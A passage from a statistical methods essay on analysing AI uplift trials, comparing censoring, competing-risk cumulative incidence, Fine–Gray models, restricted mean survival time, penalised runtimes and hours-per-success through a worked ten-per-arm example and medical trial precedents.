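How much this matters depends on how many people left early. In the laboratory trial, 58 people never succeeded at cell culture. Of these, 37 met the attendance requirement, so nearly all of their times were censored because the study ended. The other 21, ten in the internet arm and 11 in the AI arm, had left early or missed too many sessions. The assumption about leavers still affects the medians, but most of the censored times don't depend on it.

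### What would happen if nobody gave up

Rufibach argues that censoring is part of the estimation method, not the estimand. But an analyst who censors people when they quit, and then reads the curve as the share of people who would have finished, has in effect chosen the hypothetical strategy. The estimand is then the difference AI would make to finishing by a given time if nobody gave up. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) explains that imagining a world without rescue medication, the extra drugs doctors give when a treatment isn't working well enough, is equivalent to censoring patients' data from the moment they take it.

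The hazard ratio can also be read as comparing the rates at which people finish while they are still trying. Read this way, it implies nothing about what those who quit would have done. But to convert those rates into the share of people who finish, an analyst has to specify what happens to the people who quit.

*Time-to-event estimands and loss to follow-up in oncology* (2022) suggests that a hypothetical strategy is most appropriate when the event happens only because of the experiment and wouldn't happen in practice. Some quitting in uplift trials is like this. The freelancer who leaves for better-paid work is one example, since an employee with the same task would have to get it done by Friday. In misuse studies, the participants are often volunteers who lose little by stopping, and the people whom evaluators worry about may be far more determined. If the volunteers' boredom counted as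 failure, the trial could understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. (It would still say nothing about an attacker who keeps going past the trial's deadline.)

However, quitting may reflect a lack of ability as well as a lack of persistence. ICH points out that a patient's inability to tolerate a treatment may be evidence that she couldn't have had a good outcome. Similarly, someone who quits because she has no idea how to proceed might still fail if forced to continue, only later. An analyst who censors her assumes that she has the same average prospects as those still working.

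If the concern is unusually determined attackers, the principal stratum of people who would persist with or without AI may resemble them more closely. Those people may also be more skilled than the rest.

When people will also give up in practice, an estimate of AI uplift should include the effect of quitting. An employee may be free to hand a task to a colleague, and a customer may abandon a piece of software, so what would happen if nobody gave up is the wrong question. ICH considers a scenario without such events to be usually of limited interest unless researchers understand why the events would be different outside the trial. An employer whose staff can abandon tasks needs to know how many tasks they will complete when some of them quit.

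AI might also help by keeping people going. In the example with ten people per arm, two fewer people gave up with AI. If the assistant encouraged two people to continue, that is part of its uplift and may explain some of the 20-point advantage in observed finishing rates. An analyst who estimates what would happen if nobody gave up excludes that benefit from the comparison.

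## The view that giving up is a competing outcome

Someone who has given up is not going to finish. The Kaplan–Meier calculation nevertheless gave the control participant who quit at hour 2.5 a 45% chance of finishing by hour eight, because it treated her like the people still working. The alternative is to record that she stopped at hour 2.5 without finishing.

On this view, giving up is a competing event, one that prevents a participant from later finishing the task. Medical statisticians often deal with such events, because a patient who dies can't go on to relapse or recover. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) explains that an analyst who censors competing events treats them as if they don't occur in the population of interest, and so overestimates how many people will have the event being studied.

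The overestimate can be large. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* (Beyersmann, Friede and Schmoor, 2021) describes a study of 53 Covid-19 patients in which Grein and colleagues reported a Kaplan–Meier estimate that 84% would improve by day 28. Only 36 of the 53, or 68%, had improved. Letters to the journal revealed that the researchers had censored patients at death, as if they might still have improved.

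### Separate rates for finishing and giving up

An attempt can end in two ways before the deadline, and each has its own rate, which statisticians call a cause-specific hazard. For finishing, it is

h_finish(t) = P(finish between t and t + Δ, given still working at t) / Δ,

where Δ is a very short interval. The hazard of giving up has the same form, with "give up" in place of "finish". Both are rates among people who are still working. In the control arm of the ten-per-arm example, four people are working just before hour five and one of them finishes, a rate of 1/4. Five are working just before hour 4.5 and one gives up, a rate of 1/5.

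An analyst can estimate the finishing hazard by censoring people when they quit, as in an ordinary Cox regression. Beyersmann and colleagues think this has caused confusion, because the same censoring gives the wrong answer when the analyst wants the probability of finishing. That probability depends on the hazards of both finishing and quitting, since people who quit can no longer finish.

### Cumulative incidence

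The cumulative incidence of finishing is the share of all who started that have finished by time t, with those who gave up kept in the denominator. The standard way to estimate it is the Aalen–Johansen estimator:

F(t) = sum of S_all(just before each finishing time) × d/n, over all finishing times up to t.

As before, n is the number of people still working and d is the number who finish. S_all is the estimated share who have neither finished nor given up, so it falls whenever anyone does either. Each term multiplies the chance of still working by the chance of finishing at that moment.

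| Hour | Control: S_all × d/n | AI: S_all × d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 × 1/10 = 0.1 | 1.0 × 1/10 = 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 | 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 |
| 6 | nobody finishes | 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1 |
| 7 | nobody finishes | 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The estimates are 40% without AI and 60% with it. The gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 13 when the analyst censors people who give up.

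These are the shares of people who finished. If nobody leaves for outside reasons before the deadline, S_all is n divided by the ten people who started, so n cancels and each finisher adds a tenth. The curves for the two arms are identical up to hour five, after which the AI arm is ahead. The Kaplan–Meier curves had shown the control arm ahead between hours three and six only because they counted hypothetical finishes by people who had quit. The AI arm now reaches 50% at hour six and the control arm doesn't reach it by the deadline, so AI no longer looks an hour slower by the median.

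The formula becomes useful when some people leave for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose the participant who stopped at hour 2.5 had been interrupted by a fire alarm instead of giving up. Counting her as a failure would still give 40% for the control arm. The Aalen–Johansen estimator treats her time as censored and gives her the same prospects as the eight people still working when she left, of whom three finished, two gave up and three ran out of time. She therefore counts as three-eighths of a finisher, which raises the estimate to 44%. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019) explains that the plain share accounts for competing events but not for censoring, Kaplan–Meier does the reverse, and Aalen–Johansen accounts for both.

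### When the choice of method matters

How far Kaplan–Meier overestimates depends on when people give up as well as how many do. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) compares two invented groups of 100 patients, each with 30 relapses and 40 deaths without relapse. Kaplan–Meier puts the risk of relapse at 50% if all the deaths come first, and at the true figure of 30% if all the relapses come first.

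The same thing happens with tasks. If the three control participants who quit had done so before anyone finished, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of the arm finishing by hour eight would have been 57%, because four of the remaining seven finished. If they had quit after hour five, the estimate would have been the correct 40%. Censoring therefore inflates the estimate most in trials where people decide early that the task is hopeless and leave.

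Everyone in the trial has finished, has given up or is still working, so the three shares should add up to 100%. If an analyst uses Kaplan–Meier for the control arm, censoring quitters when estimating finishing and finishers when estimating quitting, the shares are 51%, 39% and 30%, which add up to 120%. In the AI arm they add up to 111%. Espuny-Pujol proposes checking routinely for an excess over 100%. If the excess is negligible, the overestimate for finishing must be too, and the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

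### Does AI make people faster, or keep them from quitting?

AI might raise the share of people who finish by increasing the rate at which people still working finish, or by reducing the rate at which they give up. Beyersmann and colleagues repeat a common recommendation to compare the arms on both hazards as well as on the cumulative incidence, since the same difference in cumulative incidence can have different causes.

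In the example, three people gave up without AI and one gave up with it. By the same rough calculation that earlier gave a ratio of 1.15 for finishing rates, people with AI gave up at about a quarter of the rate of people without it. AI seems to have affected persistence much more than speed, but four people giving up is very little evidence.

An analyst can also estimate how much of the 20-point gap each effect explains. If the control arm keeps its own finishing hazard but has the AI arm's hazard of giving up, the formula gives a cumulative incidence of 51% instead of 40%. Switching to the AI arm's finishing hazard as well brings it to 60%, so less quitting explains 11 points and faster finishing explains nine. Changing the finishing hazard first gives 47%, which attributes seven points to faster finishing and 13 to less quitting, so less quitting explains more than half of the gap in either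 order.

This calculation describes what would happen if the hazards changed, so it depends on an assumption much like independent censoring, namely that the people whom AI keeps at the task would finish at the same rate as the others still working. The 40% and 60% don't depend on that assumption. The split could still matter to an employer, because if AI helps mainly by keeping people from quitting, it may do little for staff who aren't allowed to quit.

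### The Fine–Gray model

Researchers often want one number for the difference between two cumulative incidence curves, adjusted for things like experience. The usual tool is the Fine–Gray model, a version of Cox regression that keeps people who gave up among those counted as able to finish. Just before hour five in the control arm, four people are working and three have given up, so the model counts seven people and puts the rate of finishing at 1/7, not 1/4. Repeating this at every finishing time gives

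1 − (9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7) = 0.4,

which is the correct cumulative incidence. Statisticians call the rate of 1/7 a subdistribution hazard. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, show that it equals the ordinary finishing hazard times the share of the counted people who are still working, here 1/4 × 4/7.

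They also acknowledge that the model has puzzled many people, because it counts participants who have quit as if they could still finish. This gives the right answer because the model tracks the share of everyone who started that has finished, and those who quit belong in the denominator. If other participants leave for outside reasons, the model has to give the quitters gradually less weight, because some of them would have left for those reasons too.

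In the example, a rough estimate of the Fine–Gray ratio is 1.5. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* explains that a ratio above one indicates a higher cumulative incidence, but that the ratio doesn't represent absolute risk. People with AI are also 1.5 times as likely to finish in this example (60% against 40%), but that is a coincidence. In one scenario calculated by Beyersmann and colleagues, 74% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover, so treated patients are 1.23 times as likely to recover, but the ratio is 1.44.

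The ratio also doesn't show that anyone worked faster. In another of their scenarios, a treatment leaves the recovery rate unchanged and halves the death rate, which gives a ratio of 1.18. A treatment that raises the recovery rate by half but doubles the death rate gives 1.20. An assistant that only stops people quitting could therefore produce almost the same ratio as one that speeds people up but makes many of them quit. A simulation in Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* produced a similar error. One variable affected only the competing event, yet the Fine–Gray model gave it a highly significant effect on the event of interest.

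The discomfort with the model goes back to a broader argument about which quantities are worth estimating. Andersen and Keiding's *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models* proposed three tests of whether a quantity has a practical interpretation. Carstensen's *Who needs the Cox model anyway* (2020) lists them as not conditioning on the future, not counting people after they are dead, and sticking to this world. The cumulative incidence passes all three. Fine–Gray hazards fail the second, though Carstensen calls that test disputable. Censoring people who quit and reading the curve as a probability fails the third, and timing only finishers fails the first, because it selects participants by something that happens later.

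### How a Covid-19 trial handled deaths

The closest medical precedent for an uplift trial is a trial in which the measured event is good for the patient and another event can prevent it. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from ACTT-1, which randomly assigned 1,063 hospitalised patients to the antiviral drug remdesivir or a placebo. The main outcome was the time until a patient left hospital or no longer needed medical care there, within 28 days, and some patients died before reaching it.

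The researchers couldn't combine recovery and death into one event, the way cancer trials combine relapse and death. "Time to recovery or death" would have counted a quick death as a success, just as "time until the participant finishes or gives up" would favor a tool that made people quit at once. The researchers counted patients who died as not recovered and censored them at the end of the trial rather than at death, which in effect gave them an infinite recovery time. *Endpoints for randomized controlled clinical trials for COVID-19 treatments* (2020) argues for this approach.

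The median recovery time was 11 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo, and the ratio of recovery rates was 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.55). In the final results, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, the medians were 10 and 15 days, and estimated mortality by day 29 was 11.4% with remdesivir and 15.2% with placebo.

McCaw, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *How to Quantify and Interpret Treatment Effects in Comparative Clinical Studies*, called the trial's handling of deaths "unusual" and objected to how it interacted with ordinary censoring. At the early analysis, 301 patients had neither recovered nor completed their follow-up. These patients left the calculation when their observation ended, while those who had died stayed in until the last day. People who could never recover therefore made up too large a share of the patients still in the calculation, which lowered the estimated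 recovery curve.

McCaw and colleagues instead estimated the cumulative incidence of recovery, using data they reconstructed from the published graphs. It was 60% with remdesivir and 50% with placebo by day 15, and 74% and 70% by day 28. The curves barely differed from the published ones because deaths and early censoring were fairly uncommon. But they warned of severe bias in sicker populations, where more than 30% of patients might die. More than 30% of participants could easily quit an uplift trial. If many others leave for outside reasons, the analyst should use the Aalen–Johansen estimator rather than ACTT-1's shortcut.

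Readers could easily misinterpret the trial's ratio of 1.32. The benefit was mainly that patients on remdesivir recovered sooner. McCaw and colleagues point out that the ratio doesn't mean these patients were 32% more likely to recover. By day 28, the difference in recovery was under five percentage points, and its confidence interval included zero. Because patients who died stayed in the calculation, the 1.32 was in effect a Fine–Gray ratio, so any reduction in deaths would also have raised it.

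Unlike death, giving up can be reversed. A participant who walks away in frustration might return later if the rules allow it. Researchers therefore have to decide when giving up counts as final, and in a trial lasting weeks they may not know until the deadline whether someone has quit for good.

### Quitting because of how the study works

Defenders of censoring can answer that quitting, unlike death from a disease, is often caused by the conditions of the study, as with the freelancer who leaves for better-paid work. If 30% of the control arm leaves for reasons like that, the 40% completion rate reflects the pay as well as the task.

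This is a good reason not to apply the 40% directly to a workplace, but censoring doesn't remove the problem. It relies on an assumption about how well the people who quit would have done, and the study's incentives also affected the people who stayed. Researchers who expect this kind of quitting would do better to prevent it, for instance by paying for successful completion and letting people take breaks.

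Researchers can also ask participants why they are leaving and separate the exits by reason, as Lu and colleagues did in their lupus trials. They then treat exits because of the task as competing events and exits for outside reasons as censored. The Aalen–Johansen estimator accounts for the chance that someone who left for an outside reason would have given up later. For the participant sent home by the fire alarm, that chance was two in eight.

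Some exits will remain ambiguous, and readers will disagree about how much people would quit in practice, but they can use the separate hazards to test different assumptions. If an employer thinks her staff would give up at half the rate seen in the trial, she can halve the hazard of giving up in both arms of the example and leave the finishing hazards alone. This gives cumulative incidences of 45% without AI and 62% with it, a gap of 17 points. Setting the hazard of giving up to zero gives the Kaplan–Meier estimates and their 13-point gap, and leaving it unchanged gives the 20-point gap that occurred. The 17- and 13-point gaps rest on the assumption that the people who stayed longer would finish at the same rate as everyone else still working. To make these calculations, readers need to know when people gave up in each arm, not just how many failed to finish.

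## The view that everyone should be scored up to a deadline

Cumulative incidence shows what share of people have finished by each hour, but an employer may want to know how many hours AI saves. Capping every time at the deadline is one way to get an average in hours that includes everyone. With an eight-hour deadline, finishers keep their completion times, and anyone who hasn't finished by then gets eight hours.

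The eight hours recorded for a non-finisher is the time she spent in the comparison without finishing, not an estimate of how long she would have needed. Researchers know that time even if the task would have taken her forty hours. Differences between very long times also rarely matter in practice. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) makes this point about programs for hard problems, some of which would run for years if nobody stopped them. Anyone waiting for an answer will eventually stop the program and turn to a backup plan, so a run that needs a thousand years is no better than one that needs a trillion.

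### Restricted mean survival time

Statisticians call the average of the capped times the restricted mean survival time, or RMST. If T is the completion time (infinite for someone who would never finish) and τ is the deadline, then

RMST = average of min(T, τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt,

which is the area under the unfinished curve up to the deadline. Voinot and colleagues derive the second equality from a general fact: the average of any quantity that can't be negative equals the area under the curve showing what share of people exceed each value.

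Counting person-hours gives the same result. In the control arm of the ten-per-arm example, ten people are unfinished during each of the first two hours, nine during the third, eight during the fourth, seven during the fifth and six during each of the last three. The total is 20 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 18 = 62 person-hours, or 6.2 hours per person. Adding up the capped times, 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 × 8, also gives 62. The AI arm averages 5.9 hours, so AI saves an average of 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, for each person who starts.

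If nobody leaves for outside reasons, an analyst can also calculate RMST from the two numbers that a finisher-only analysis reports:

RMST = τ − share finished × (τ − finishers' average time).

If non-finishers are counted as taking the full 8 hours, the mean time is 8 − 0.4 × (8 − 3.5) = 6.2 hours for the control arm and 8 − 0.6 × (8 − 4.5) = 5.9 hours for the AI arm. AI users who finished took an hour longer on average, but the AI arm's overall mean is lower because 60% of its participants finished, compared with 40% in the control arm.

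*Vignette for survRM2 package* (Uno, 2017) describes three ways to compare the arms. The difference in RMST is −0.3 hours, and the ratio is 5.9/6.2, or 0.95. The third comparison uses the area above the curve. In medicine, this is the time patients lost by dying before the cut-off. For a task, it is the time people had left when they finished, counted as zero for those who didn't finish. It averages 1.8 hours without AI and 2.1 with it, a ratio of 1.17. The same result can therefore be reported as 5% less time spent or 17% more time left over.

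Medical researchers have turned to RMST mainly because of doubts about hazard ratios. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it because it is valid whatever the shape of the two curves, without requiring proportional hazards. The difference in RMST is the area between the curves, and if they cross, periods when one arm is ahead offset periods when the other is. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* adds that comparing the curves themselves avoids the selection problem built into hazard ratios.

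### RMST doesn't settle how to treat people who give up

The figures of 6.2 and 5.9 hours count people who gave up as unfinished until hour eight. An analyst who censors them instead would take the area under the Kaplan–Meier curves:

- Control: 2 + 0.9 + 0.788 + 0.656 + 3 × 0.492 = 5.82 hours.
- AI: 2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.48 + 0.36 = 5.84 hours.

Censoring the people who gave up eliminates the 18-minute saving. It lowers the control average by almost 0.4 hours and the AI average by less than 0.1, because more people gave up without AI and they did so earlier. Without censoring, RMST measures the average time the task stayed unfinished given how people actually behaved, while the censored version estimates what that average would be if nobody gave up. Researchers who use RMST still have to choose between these estimands.

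Counting eight hours for someone who quit at hour 2.5 is reasonable if the employer is waiting for the software, because it is unfinished at hour eight whether she quit or kept trying and failed. It may still seem unfair, since she had the other five and a half hours free for something else. It is also a poor measure of labour costs, because an employer who pays by the hour would owe her for only two and a half.

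### How precise the average is

If nobody is censored before the deadline, the capped times are ordinary numbers, and the standard error of their mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Royston and Parmar express the variance of the capped times through the curve:

variance = 2 ∫₀^τ t S(t) dt − RMST².

For the control arm this is 43.8 − 6.2² = 5.36, a standard deviation of 2.3 hours.

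With censoring, the uncertainty also depends on how many people are still under observation at each finish. Sun, Schaubel and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Restriction Time*, use the standard formula, which for one arm comes to

variance of the estimated RMST = sum of d/(n(n − d)) × A(t)², over all finishing times up to τ.

As before, n is the number of people still working and d is the number who finish. A(t) is the area under the curve from finishing time t to the deadline. A(t) is included because an error in the size of one downward step shifts the rest of the curve.

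Adding the variances of the two arms gives a standard error of about one hour for the difference, so the 95% interval runs from AI saving 2.3 hours to AI adding 1.7. If the analyst censors people who gave up, the interval is about two hours either side of zero. For comparison, Uno's worked example is a trial of 312 patients with a liver disease, in which those on the drug lived 0.14 years less than those on placebo over ten years of follow-up. The interval ran from 0.94 years less to 0.67 years more, so the trial found no benefit and ruled out a large one, which a trial of twenty people attempting a programming task can't do.

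A bigger trial would help, but RMST is an inefficient way to detect this particular effect because the two extra AI users finished at hours six and seven, which took only three hours off the arm's total. Royston and Parmar's sample-size formula gives nearly 1,200 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a true saving of 0.3 hours with this much variation. A similar calculation for detecting the difference between 40% and 60% finishing gives about 130 per arm.

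The RMST test needs fewer patients than the log-rank test when the benefit comes early. Royston and Parmar calculated sample sizes for a cancer treatment whose effect is strong at first and then fades. In one design, the RMST test needed 324 patients and the log-rank test 412. When the hazard ratio stayed constant, the numbers were nearly equal, at 424 and 415.

### Choosing the deadline in advance

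How much time AI saves depends on the deadline. Counting non-finishers up to the deadline gives the following averages in the example.

| Deadline | Control | AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 7 hours | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 hours | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |

A researcher who stopped the trial at hour five would find that AI saved no time. If the trial had continued for 24 hours and nobody else had finished, the saving would have reached 3.5 hours, because each hour after the eighth would have added 0.2 hours, the difference between the two groups in the share of participants who finished. The claim that AI saves 18 minutes is therefore incomplete without the eight-hour deadline.

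Choosing the cut-off gives researchers some freedom to pick a flattering result. Royston and Parmar acknowledge that it is tempting to pick the one that gives the most significant difference, and want the main analysis to use a cut-off fixed in advance. They suggest planning a trial around the cut-off that needs the fewest participants, given the expected pattern of the effect. In one of their designs, that cut-off was 7.5 years for a constant effect and 4.3 years for a fading one.

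Sun and colleagues propose using the data to choose the cut-off. An early cut-off can miss a late benefit, while a late one makes the estimate noisier, so their method picks the cut-off with the largest difference relative to its standard error and then corrects for having tried several. They reanalysed a trial of 866 patients with pancreatic cancer in which the survival curves separated clearly for the first 18 months, and their method detected a significant benefit where the log-rank test had not.

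With the correction, choosing the deadline that makes a difference easiest to detect is a legitimate way to test whether a treatment has any effect. It is less suitable for estimating how much time AI saves, because an employer may have a different deadline. If her team has a working day for each task, the trial should compare times up to eight hours, even if the difference is clearest at five.

Researchers also need enough people still under observation at the deadline they choose. Uno advises checking that each arm has enough for the curves to be stable, and his software rejects a deadline later than the end of either arm's data. This is seldom a problem in an uplift trial where everyone has the same eight hours, but it can be if many people leave for outside reasons or if some joined too late to have the full time.

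### When few people finish

If hardly anyone finishes, RMST is close to the deadline in both arms, so it can't differ much between them. Suppose the deadline is eight hours, and 5% of people finish without AI and 10% with it, taking an average of six hours in both arms. The RMST is 8 − 0.05 × 2 = 7.9 hours without AI and 8 − 0.10 × 2 = 7.8 hours with it. AI doubles the share of people who finish, but reduces RMST by only six minutes, or about 1%.

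Royston and Parmar show the same ceiling effect in two cancer trials whose hazard ratios were almost equally far from one, though in opposite directions. Over five years, the difference in average survival was about one month in ASTEC, a trial in endometrial cancer, and about three and a half months in OE02, a trial in oesophageal cancer. The difference was smaller in ASTEC because far fewer patients died, 188 of 1,394 compared with 655 of 802 in OE02.

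They consider this a strength, because a hazard ratio can look impressive when the treatment makes little difference to how long people live. The same reasoning works for an employer, since a tool isn't saving staff much time if 90% of attempts fail even with AI. But it doesn't work for a study of misuse, where the concern is that anyone succeeds at all, and a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% matters far more than saving six minutes. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of each arm succeeded at three of the tasks. If participants who left are counted as failures, RMST for these tasks must be more than four-fifths of the time allowed, regardless of AI's effect.

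The ratio of time to spare avoids the problem in the invented case, since time to spare doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 hours. However, the ratio doesn't show how small both numbers are, so researchers should report it with the shares of participants who finished.

### Putting a price on failure

A participant who finishes a minute before the deadline gets almost the same capped time as someone who never finishes. Graham and colleagues object that ranking programs by capped time amounts to placing no value on solving the problem. If solving it had value, a run that found the answer at the last moment would count for much more than one that found nothing.

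A more charitable reading follows from another part of their analysis. Suppose only success matters, but the deadline is unpredictable and equally likely to fall at any point in the eight hours. Someone who finishes at hour t is in time with probability 1 − t/8. Averaged over everyone in the example, this probability is 22.5% without AI and 26.3% with it, and it equals 1 − RMST/8. RMST therefore suits a team that might have to deliver at any moment. For a team with a firm deadline at hour eight, finishing at hour two is no better than finishing at hour seven, so the share finished is the better measure.

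People who compare algorithms often add a penalty for failure. Penalised average runtime, or PAR-k, counts every failed run as k times the deadline. Graham and colleagues note that the 2021 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logic problems, used k = 2, and *Run2Survive* (2020), which predicts which program will solve a given problem fastest, uses k = 10. The formula is equivalent to

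PAR-k = RMST + (k − 1) × τ × share who did not finish,

so k expresses how much a success is worth. With an eight-hour deadline, k = 2 says that finishing is worth eight hours on top of any time saved, and k = 10 says that it is worth 72.

In the example, AI's measured benefit depends heavily on the choice of k. The table also includes two other scores that use everyone's data.

| Score | Control | AI | Change with AI |
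|---|---|---|---|
| RMST, people who gave up censored | 5.82 hours | 5.84 hours | almost none |
| RMST, all non-finishers at 8 hours (PAR-1) | 6.2 hours | 5.9 hours | 5% lower |
| PAR-2 | 11.0 hours | 9.1 hours | 17% lower |
| PAR-10 | 49.4 hours | 34.7 hours | 30% lower |
| Average speed, non-finishers at zero | 0.128 tasks per hour | 0.159 tasks per hour | 24% higher |
| Hours worked per success | 12.1 | 9.4 | 22% lower |

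As k grows, the finishers' times matter less, and the ratio of the two scores approaches the ratio of the failure rates (40% to 60%, a third lower). Using a large penalty is therefore an indirect way of comparing how many people failed. Graham and colleagues also point out that a penalised average can, oddly, fall when the deadline is extended. The AI arm's PAR-10 is 31.4 hours with a five-hour deadline and 30.7 with a seven-hour one, because two more people finish and avoid the large penalty.

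The penalty doesn't always change which option ranks first. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three computational approaches on 240 problems with a five-minute limit. The best solved 213 and the worst 89, and the order was the same for k = 1, 2 and 10. The worst approach's score was 3.6 times the best one's at k = 1, which adds no penalty, and 5.3 times at k = 10. The order reverses for average time on solved problems, inferred from the published figures. The approach that solved the fewest problems averaged about 20 seconds and the one that solved the most averaged 23, so comparing times on solved problems alone would have ranked the worst approach first.

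When contestants are closer together, the scoring rule can decide the winner. Graham and colleagues rescored one track of the 2021 SAT Competition with several rules, each reflecting a different assumption about how quickly an answer loses its value, and every rule produced a different top three. The rule also matters when software optimises for it, as in Hutter, Hoos and colleagues' *ParamILS* (2014), which searches for the program settings with the lowest average running time. Graham and colleagues compared 972 versions of one solver and found that the best version under one rule could deliver as little as 63% of the attainable value under another.

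### Average speed

Another way to include everyone is to average speeds instead of times. Someone who finishes in two hours has a speed of half a task per hour, and someone who never finishes has a speed of zero, so no penalty or assumption is needed. In the example, average speed is 24% higher with AI.

Speed also depends less on the deadline than RMST does, because a later deadline adds only the small contributions of people who finish late. Graham and colleagues show that average speed is the natural score for someone who knows only the rough order of magnitude of the deadline. Under this score, taking twice as long always halves the value of a result.

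A few very fast people can dominate the average speed. If the quickest AI user had finished in half an hour instead of two hours, the AI arm's average speed would have nearly doubled, from 0.159 to 0.309 tasks per hour, while its restricted mean survival time (RMST) would have fallen by only nine minutes. An employer would hardly consider the tool twice as good because one person saved an hour and a half. A wrong answer that the checks missed could have the same effect, because people sometimes reach wrong answers very quickly.

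### Hours worked per success

An employer who pays by the hour may care most about what each completed task costs her. She can work this out by dividing the total hours worked, including the hours of people who failed, by the number of successes. The control arm worked 48.5 hours for four successes, or 12.1 hours per success. The AI arm worked 56.5 hours for six, or 9.4 hours per success.

Researchers who test optimisation algorithms use the same measure. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, call it the average runtime and write it as

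hours per success = average time of successes + (1 − p)/p × average time of failures,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. For the control arm this is 3.5 + (0.6/0.4) × 5.75 = 12.1 hours. They interpret it as the expected time to solve a problem by starting again after every failure until an attempt succeeds. This means that it can compare algorithms with very different success rates, and it doesn't have RMST's ceiling. In the earlier case where AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, hours per success fall from 158 to 78 if everyone who fails works until the deadline.

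The interpretation depends on each new attempt having the same chance of success as the last. That is plausible for an algorithm that starts from a new random point each time. It may be roughly true when a manager hands a failed task to another randomly chosen employee. It is doubtful when the same person tries again, because they may have learned something or may still be stuck. The assumption also fails if some tasks are much harder than others, because the tasks left after a first failure will mostly be the hard ones.

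Hours per success also depend on when people stop trying. Hansen and colleagues call this a drawback if stopping is a trivial detail, and an advantage if knowing when to stop is part of what makes an algorithm good. In the example, stopping times can reverse the result. If the trial had ended at hour five, each arm would have had four successes. The control arm would have worked 39.5 hours, or 9.9 per success, and the AI arm 44 hours, or 11 per success. AI would look worse only because three control participants had quit by then and stopped adding hours, while nobody using AI had.

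When researchers impose the time limit, the measure also treats someone still working at hour eight as a complete failure, although she might have needed only another ten minutes. Hansen and colleagues warn that the result is likely to be too pessimistic if the experiment imposes the limit and fewer than half of attempts succeed. The control arm's success rate, 40%, is below that threshold. The measure is also unstable when successes are rare, and undefined when there are none. If the control participant who finished at hour five had still been working at hour eight, the control figure would have been 17.2 hours instead of 12.1.

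An employer who doesn't believe the restart assumption can still compare the extra hours worked with the extra successes. People with AI worked an average of 0.8 hours longer (5.65 against 4.85) and were 20 percentage points more likely to succeed, so each additional success took 0.8/0.2, or four, extra hours of work. On these numbers, the tool is worth having if a finished task is worth more to her than four hours of pay, before counting the tool's price.

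### Fixing the time and measuring what people achieve

All of these scores still depend on when people finished. A more radical approach is to give everyone the same amount of time and measure only what they have achieved by the end, so nobody needs a completion time. A participant who gives up at hour 2.5 is scored on what she had produced by then, and only people who leave for outside reasons have missing results.

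The simplest such measure is the share who finished, 40% against 60% in the example. It is easy to explain and has no ceiling problem when few people finish, but it ignores speed. If AI had halved every finisher's time without helping anyone else finish, the share would have been the same.

It also ignores partial progress. Suppose the programming task has ten automatic tests, and at hour eight the three people still working in the AI arm pass nine of them while the three in the control arm pass two. All six people would count the same under every score so far. Counting completed steps captures the difference, but the analyst then has to decide how much weight to give each step, since the tenth test might be harder than the first nine combined. In a dangerous laboratory procedure, someone who completes nine steps out of ten still doesn't have the product, so the average number of steps could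 suggest substantial uplift even if nobody became able to do any harm. That average could also give early warning that people are getting close.

Some tasks have no natural finish and produce a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs. RE-Bench is a set of seven difficult tasks of this kind in machine learning research engineering. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR rates every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, instead of timing how long people take to reach a target. The human attempts show how well people do in about that time.

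METR needed a pass or fail for each AI run in order to combine RE-Bench with other tasks, so it set the pass mark for each RE-Bench task at the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours. This makes the results comparable, but RE-Bench's eight hours is how long people worked, while the length of most other tasks is how long successful people took. If the human scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of the people whose attempts set the pass mark would fail.

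Hansen and colleagues think that fixing the time and comparing results is generally worse than fixing a target and comparing times. If one algorithm has half the remaining error of another after the same amount of computing, it is unclear how much better it is, because halving the error might be trivial or nearly impossible. If it reaches a target in half the time, the meaning is clear. Similarly, for people, "AI users scored 15% higher" is hard to interpret unless readers know how much extra work it takes to raise a score by 15%.

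Measuring time to a target works only if most people reach it. When they don't, Hansen and colleagues suggest running the attempt for longer, simulating restarts, or using final quality only as a ranking. Researchers often can't keep participants for longer, and simulating restarts is doubtful for people, which leaves the ranking. Fixed-time scores have the opposite problem when a task is too easy, because people reach the top score before time runs out and researchers can't tell them apart.

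A ranking needs no units, and it can include completion times. The analyst compares each AI user with each control participant and counts how often each group did better. Finishing beats not finishing, and an earlier finish beats a later one. Of the 100 pairs in the example, the AI user does better in 42, the control participant in 30, and 28 are ties. The ranking favours AI without any penalty factor or restart assumption, but it doesn't show by how much, because finishing a minute sooner counts as much as finishing when the control participant didn't.

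## Do people stop for reasons linked to how long they would have needed?

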